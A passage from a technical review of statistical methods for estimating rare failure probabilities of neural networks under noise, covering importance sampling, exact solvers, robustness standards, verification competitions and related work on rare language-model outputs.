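The attack may find the right region but not the nearest point in it. In the earlier example of a flat boundary 6 standard deviations away, if the attack returns a point on the boundary that is too far from the original image, the estimate is still unbiased, but its variance grows by a factor of $e^{d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between that point and the true $x^*$.

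| Point found by the attack | Draws for a 10 per cent error |
|---|---|
| Exactly $x^*$ | 690 |
| 10 per cent too far | 1.5 million |
| 20 per cent too far | 6 billion |
| 30 per cent too far | 48 trillion |

At 30 per cent, importance sampling is far worse than crude Monte Carlo. With too few draws, nearly all the samples have tiny weights and the rare samples with huge weights, which would correct the average, don't appear, so the typical estimate is much too low.

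This error is harder to avoid in high dimension. On MNIST, the attack's point is 10 per cent too far if each pixel is off by about 0.1 standard deviations. On ImageNet, an error of 0.007 standard deviations per value is enough. This probably helps explain why the method doesn't extend to ImageNet, although Tit and Furon may have had other obstacles in mind. Users can partly check for the error by comparing the direction of the gradient with that of the attack's point, since the two are the same at the true $x^*$. A large angle between them means that the attack stopped too early.

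No such check reveals a region that the attack has missed completely. Suppose that the attack finds a flat boundary at 7 standard deviations, but there is another at 6 in a perpendicular direction. The true $p$ is about $10^{-9}$. Samples centred on the first boundary reach the second only about once in a billion draws, so the estimate will almost certainly be about $1.3\times10^{-12}$, nearly 800 times too low. The error bar will still be narrow, because it is calculated only from the samples drawn. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), on testing self-driving cars, warns that such underestimates are dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

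Attackers have little reason to care about this, since they need only one failing image. *RADIUM* (2024), on failures in robots, makes the same criticism of adversarial searches, saying that they are typically greedy and so find failures that lack diversity. Running the attack from many starting points would help, but it can't prove that no failures remain.

### Finding every region

An exact solver can give that proof on small networks. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022) use one instead of the attack that Tit and Furon use. The solver handles mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables have to be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.

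The solver first finds the failing point nearest the centre, $a_1$. Sampling from a Gaussian centred on $a_1$ is safe for failures on the far side of the plane through $a_1$ perpendicular to the line from the centre, because their weights are at most $\exp(-|a_1|^2/2)$. On the near side the weights can be enormous, which is how a missed region ruins the estimate. Bai and colleagues therefore remove the far side from the search and use the solver to find the nearest failure in what remains. They repeat this until no failing point is left, then sample from an equal mixture of Gaussians centred on all the points found, which they call dominating points.

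They prove that this is efficient when the network is piecewise linear, the noise is Gaussian, and failure means that the output exceeds a threshold γ. As γ rises, $p$ shrinks exponentially, but the relative variance of the estimate grows at most polynomially in γ, whereas that of crude Monte Carlo grows exponentially. The theorem describes what happens as failures become rarer, so it doesn't give the number of samples needed for a particular network.

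Their most realistic experiment used a network that classifies telescope images from ten numerical features. The network had only two hidden layers of 20 units, yet its failures around a single input had 217 dominating points. Those of a random forest trained on the same data had 53. With 50,000 samples per estimate, the confidence intervals were tight for both models. Tight intervals are better evidence here than they would be after an attack, because the solver had already ruled out any further failure regions.

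The 217 points are a reason for caution about any method that relies on a single point. The count may exaggerate the problem, since the probability falls very quickly with distance and most of the points may contribute almost nothing. But a network with 40 hidden units is tiny, and larger ones can divide the space into far more pieces. Like Reluplex, the exact search is also unlikely to scale to large image classifiers, although the solver found the first dominating point in under half a second in toy networks of up to 200 units. Tit and Furon gave up the guarantee that the search is complete, which allowed them to work with images.

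### The thesis and the Thales package

The University of Rennes accepted Tit's doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (Tit, 2024), in April 2024. A key achievement, according to Tit, is a new algorithm that makes importance sampling easier to apply to differentiable classifiers. Tit also stresses that traditional reliability methods are difficult to apply to complex, high-dimensional data.

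Two months later Thales, where Tit had worked, released some of these methods in *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), an open-source Python package. It takes a trained network and a set of labelled examples, and estimates the violation probability around each example under Gaussian or uniform noise. The initial version offers crude Monte Carlo, FORM and importance sampling. For FORM and importance sampling, the user also chooses how to search for the most probable failure point. The options include a Newton search, which uses gradients, and adversarial attacks from the existing Foolbox library. The package doesn't list SORM, cross-entropy sampling, the Last Particle test or the gradient-informed estimator of 2023 among its estimators.

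A user can repeat each estimate several times to measure its variance and help expose unstable weights. But if the search returns the same point every time, all the repetitions will miss the same failure regions and produce the same wrong estimate.

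## 2024 to 2026: what the authors claim and how robustness is assessed now

By 2024, Tit, Furon and Rousset could estimate very small failure probabilities for at least some networks. In a lecture that year at a cybersecurity summer school in Caen, Furon questioned how useful such estimates are.

### Furon's doubts

Furon introduces the statistical approach by remarking that "formal methods are not so formal". The remark follows a list of verification methods, most of them relaxations like DeepPoly. It is unfair as a criticism of the relaxations, because their certificates are still proofs.

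The remark is fairer if it refers to rounding errors, which still cause trouble. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, used to accept counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. A counterexample whose output misses by up to $10^{-4}$ still earns full points, but it no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases will still depend on the software that runs the network. Sampling largely avoids this problem because it tests the network as it runs, including its rounding errors.

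Furon concludes from the experiments that classifiers are "extremely robust" to random noise, although this is hard to certify. On the same slide, he asks "Does it matter?" and gives two reasons for doubt. The networks make ordinary errors on about 1 per cent of inputs for ACAS Xu and 20 per cent for ImageNet, far above the tiny probabilities of failure under random noise. The result also doesn't show how to make a network more robust.

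The lecture defines three properties: generalization, which means working as expected on new data that resemble the training data, robustness to innocuous disturbances, and security against malicious ones. Furon illustrates the gap between robustness and security with photographs that a classifier gets right until someone alters them enough. The table gives the size of the alteration in each case as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. A black-box attacker sees only the network's answers, while a white-box attacker can also compute gradients.

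| Photograph | Random noise | JPEG compression | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nail | 84.9 | 28.8 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| Prayer rug | 79.1 | 42.0 | 19.2 | 0.5 |
| Lawn mower | 73.2 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 0.14 |

Random noise has to be roughly 160 to 520 times stronger than a white-box attack, which is close to the factor of about 390 between random and gradient steps on an ImageNet photograph. A network can therefore be very robust in Furon's sense and still be easy to attack.

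### What a tiny probability adds

Furon's point about ordinary errors is easy to quantify. Suppose a network misclassifies 20 per cent of clean images, and noise never corrects an error. If $\bar p$ is the mean violation probability over the other 80 per cent, the error rate under noise is

$$0.20+0.80\,\bar p$$

This is 20.08 per cent with $\bar p=10^{-3}$ and 20.00 per cent with $\bar p=10^{-15}$. Tit and colleagues left out the first term in their 2021 test because they selected only correctly classified photographs.

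The worst images also dominate the mean. If 999 images have $p=10^{-12}$ and one has $p=10^{-2}$, that one image accounts for nearly all of $\bar p = 10^{-5}$. Crude Monte Carlo with 1,000 draws per image would almost certainly find it. Anyone who only wants the average failure rate of an image classifier rarely needs a rare-event method.

The objection is weaker for ACAS Xu. Its safety properties cover whole regions of encounters between aircraft, so there is no separate group of clean inputs that the networks already get wrong. The 1 per cent is probably how often the networks disagree with the 2-gigabyte lookup table they compress, which is different from violating a safety property. A very small $p$ is most useful here, because a single violation may be serious and the specification defines exactly what the networks must not do.

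### Which noise?

All these probabilities depend on the noise model, and small ones depend on it heavily. For the flat boundary 6 standard deviations away, $p$ is about $10^{-9}$. If the real noise is 10 per cent stronger than the model assumes, $p$ is 25 times larger, and if it is 20 per cent stronger, $p$ is 290 times larger. Knowing $p$ to within 10 per cent requires knowing the noise strength to within about 0.3 per cent. In most applications the uncertainty about the noise will be far larger than the sampling error that the 2023 and 2024 estimators reduce.

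Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, try to remove this dependence. They cite the 2021 and 2023 papers among the many that assume a known distribution, and argue that in practice users almost never know it. Their measure is the lowest share of correct answers under any distribution ω in an admissible set $P$:

$$\inf_{\omega\in P}\;\Pr_{\varepsilon\sim\omega}\big(\text{the network classifies } x+\varepsilon \text{ correctly}\big)$$

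If $P$ contains every distribution within the allowed range, the worst one puts all its probability on a single failing image, and the measure becomes adversarial robustness. Wang and colleagues restrict $P$ to mixtures of a few Gaussians, seven in their main experiments. A small network takes features of the image as input and outputs the mixture's weights, means and covariances. The program draws low-resolution noise from the mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image and squeezes it into the allowed range. It adjusts the mixture over 50 passes through the training data to make the classifier fail as often as possible. It then draws noise from the final mixture for each test image and counts the failures.

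They tested 12 combinations of network and dataset, changing each pixel by up to 16/255 (about 0.06) and counting only images that the network classified correctly without noise. Between 83 and 97 per cent of answers stayed correct under uniform noise, and between 52 and 87 per cent under the learned noise. At most 0.02 per cent stayed correct under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Furon's "extremely robust" needs qualifying even for uniform noise, since one CIFAR-100 network failed on about 17 per cent of draws.

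At ICML 2026, Wang and colleagues also presented results for networks trained on adversarial examples. Scores under Gaussian and uniform noise rose to between 99.70 and 99.97 per cent, which they call saturated and uninformative, while scores under learned noise ranged from 89.54 to 96.33 per cent. The Gaussian and uniform scores look saturated partly because they are expressed as percentages. A network that scores 99.84 per cent fails about five times as often as one that scores 99.97, and rare-event estimators are designed to measure such differences.

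Their figures also show how much the choice of noise can matter. The last two columns below give a ResNet18 network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 multiplied by the share of its answers that stay correct, assuming the same noise range in both rows.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Still correct, uniform noise | Still correct, learned noise | Overall accuracy, uniform noise | Overall accuracy, learned noise |
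|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.7% | 97.2% | 76.3% | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| Adversarial | 72.4% | 99.8% | 95.6% | 72.3% | 69.2% |

Under uniform noise, adversarial training makes the network more robust but much worse overall, which illustrates Furon's question "Does it matter?" Under the learned noise, the adversarially trained network is slightly better overall. A buyer choosing between the two networks would need to know which kind of noise to expect.

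The learned distribution is less conservative than it sounds. Mixtures that depend on the label alone, or on neither the image nor the label, are special cases of a mixture that can depend on both, so the minimum score for the general mixture can't be higher than theirs. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, however, Wang and colleagues report 76.27 per cent when the noise depends on both, 73.25 when it depends on neither and 64.88 when it depends on the label alone. The optimiser therefore missed the minimum by at least 11 points when the noise depends on both, which is the setting they use for their main results, and the true worst case may be lower than 64.88. The score also varies with the network that supplies the image features. With features from ResNet50, all four CIFAR-10 classifiers score between 86.0 and 86.8 per cent, so part of the apparent difference between classifiers comes from the choice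 of feature network.

A fixed noise model is still the better choice when engineers know the physical source of the noise. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe tools from the French research programme Confiance.ai that link each type of disturbance to a cause: Gaussian noise to electrical effects, Poisson noise to heat, blur to camera vibration, and missing lines of pixels to sensor failure. Engineers can measure these effects on the actual camera. Camera noise can't depend on whether the object is a cat or a dog, so a score that allows for noise that does is needlessly pessimistic. The measured noise model will still have some error, so it is sensible to repeat the estimate with noise 10 or 20 per cent stronger.

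*Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, avoids a noise model by treating the choice of image as random. For each correctly classified image, they use a formal verifier to find the largest perturbation size at which no failure exists, or a lower bound on it. The robustness margin is a low quantile of these sizes. With a permitted error σ of 0.05, for example, it is the size that 95 per cent of images can withstand. They needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, or about 100 if they assumed that the sizes follow a log-normal distribution.

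This approach covers attacks as well as noise, but it only works for networks that a verifier can handle, and it ignores images the network already misclassifies. It is also unsuited to very small probabilities, because a user has to verify about $3/\sigma$ images to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one below the σ-quantile. That means 60 images for σ = 0.05 and three million for $\sigma=10^{-6}$. The log-normal assumption would allow extrapolation from fewer images, but the result would then depend on the assumed tail, much as $p$ depends on the noise model.

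### Formal verification since 2021

In the lecture, Furon also remarks that the literature on formal proofs had no results for inputs and models as large as those of ImageNet. Developers have since built more ambitious verification tools. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, computes bounds layer by layer, as DeepPoly does, but on a GPU. When the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the problem into cases, as Reluplex does, and computes tighter bounds for each. Researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

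The competition has a benchmark from 2022 based on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some of its properties allow a single pixel to change and others allow all 150,528 input values to change. Nine of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition were entered in this benchmark. So Furon's remark is out of date if it means that nobody tries to verify networks of this size.

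It is still true of scale, however. The benchmark has 18 properties of one network, whereas Tit and colleagues ran 600 ImageNet tests on two networks, all with every pixel free to change. Most of the other image classifiers in the competition are much smaller. Its vision transformer benchmark uses networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters, because the designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads in response to the difficulty of verifying such networks.

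The scoring rules are a useful standard for judging statistical certificates. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so issuing certificates gains points overall only if fewer than one in 16 is wrong. Last Particle's nine disputed ACAS Xu certificates in 2021 were one in 13 of those that ERAN could check. If ERAN was right, Last Particle would have lost points overall under these rules. Some competitors use statistics. Ladner and colleagues list SobolBox, which came twelfth and can certify using sampling and optimisation, and NNV, which came fifth and includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

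### A draft standard

In December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft standard, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first example in its clause on "statistical reliability engineering" is the 2021 test of Tit, Furon and Rousset, followed by the importance splitting of Webb and colleagues. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to its entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the document as a draft under development.

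Under the draft, an organisation must document the system's intended domain and justify its thresholds. It must test each disturbance separately where possible, and test meaningful combinations. For the reliability methods, it must set the critical probability before the assessment, considering the task and the context. The network then counts as robust if its violation probability is below that level.

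The clause is close to the 2021 procedure, but it treats the violation probability as if the user could know it, and it doesn't require a significance level α or any check that the samples have mixed properly. Two organisations could run the same algorithm, one with 20 moves per particle and the other with 2,000, and both could report a pass. The draft correctly says that statistical methods aren't sound, but it overstates their coverage when it says they "can explore the entire input space", because a few thousand network calls explore very little of a space with 150,000 dimensions.

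### From one image to a whole system

A defence or transport customer needs to know how often the whole system will fail. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to estimate this from local results. The team included Xingyu Zhao, who later worked on the non-parametric measure, and two researchers from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

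They start from the level of risk that is acceptable for the whole system, which might be that of a human operator or of an equivalent system without AI. Engineers list the possible hazards, then use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to work out how often the classifier may fail. To check the classifier against this requirement, they combine local failure probabilities with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. In simplified form,

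$$\lambda=\sum_i w_i\lambda_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of inputs that fall in region $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that region.

Suppose a vehicle's camera sees clear conditions 90 per cent of the time, dusk 9.9 per cent and fog 0.1 per cent, and the failure probabilities in these conditions are $10^{-6}$, $10^{-4}$ and 0.05 respectively. The overall failure probability is about $6\times10^{-5}$, and fog accounts for more than 80 per cent of it. Reducing the failure probability in clear conditions to $10^{-15}$ would lower the total by less than 2 per cent.

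The method also deals with Furon's objection about ordinary errors. Dong and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the true label, so a region around an image that the network already misclassifies gets a high $\lambda_i$ and raises the total. A violation probability from Last Particle or importance sampling could serve as one of the $\lambda_i$, provided the region is small enough for every input in it to have the same true label. The weights are harder to obtain because few developers know how often each kind of image will occur in use. In this example, a mistake in the weight for fog would matter far more than any sampling error.

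### Rare outputs of language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a similar problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often small models produce a particular unlikely word or word fragment when given a random prompt. They compared importance sampling, which searches for prompts that lead to the rare output, with methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate to its tail. Both did better than crude Monte Carlo, and importance sampling did best.

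In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each prompt in a set leads to a harmful response. They then used the largest of these probabilities to predict the worst case among up to a thousand times as many prompts. The forecast depends on the assumed distribution of prompts, much as $p$ depends on the noise model. Importance sampling predates the work of Tit and colleagues by decades, so its use here isn't evidence that they influenced research on language models.
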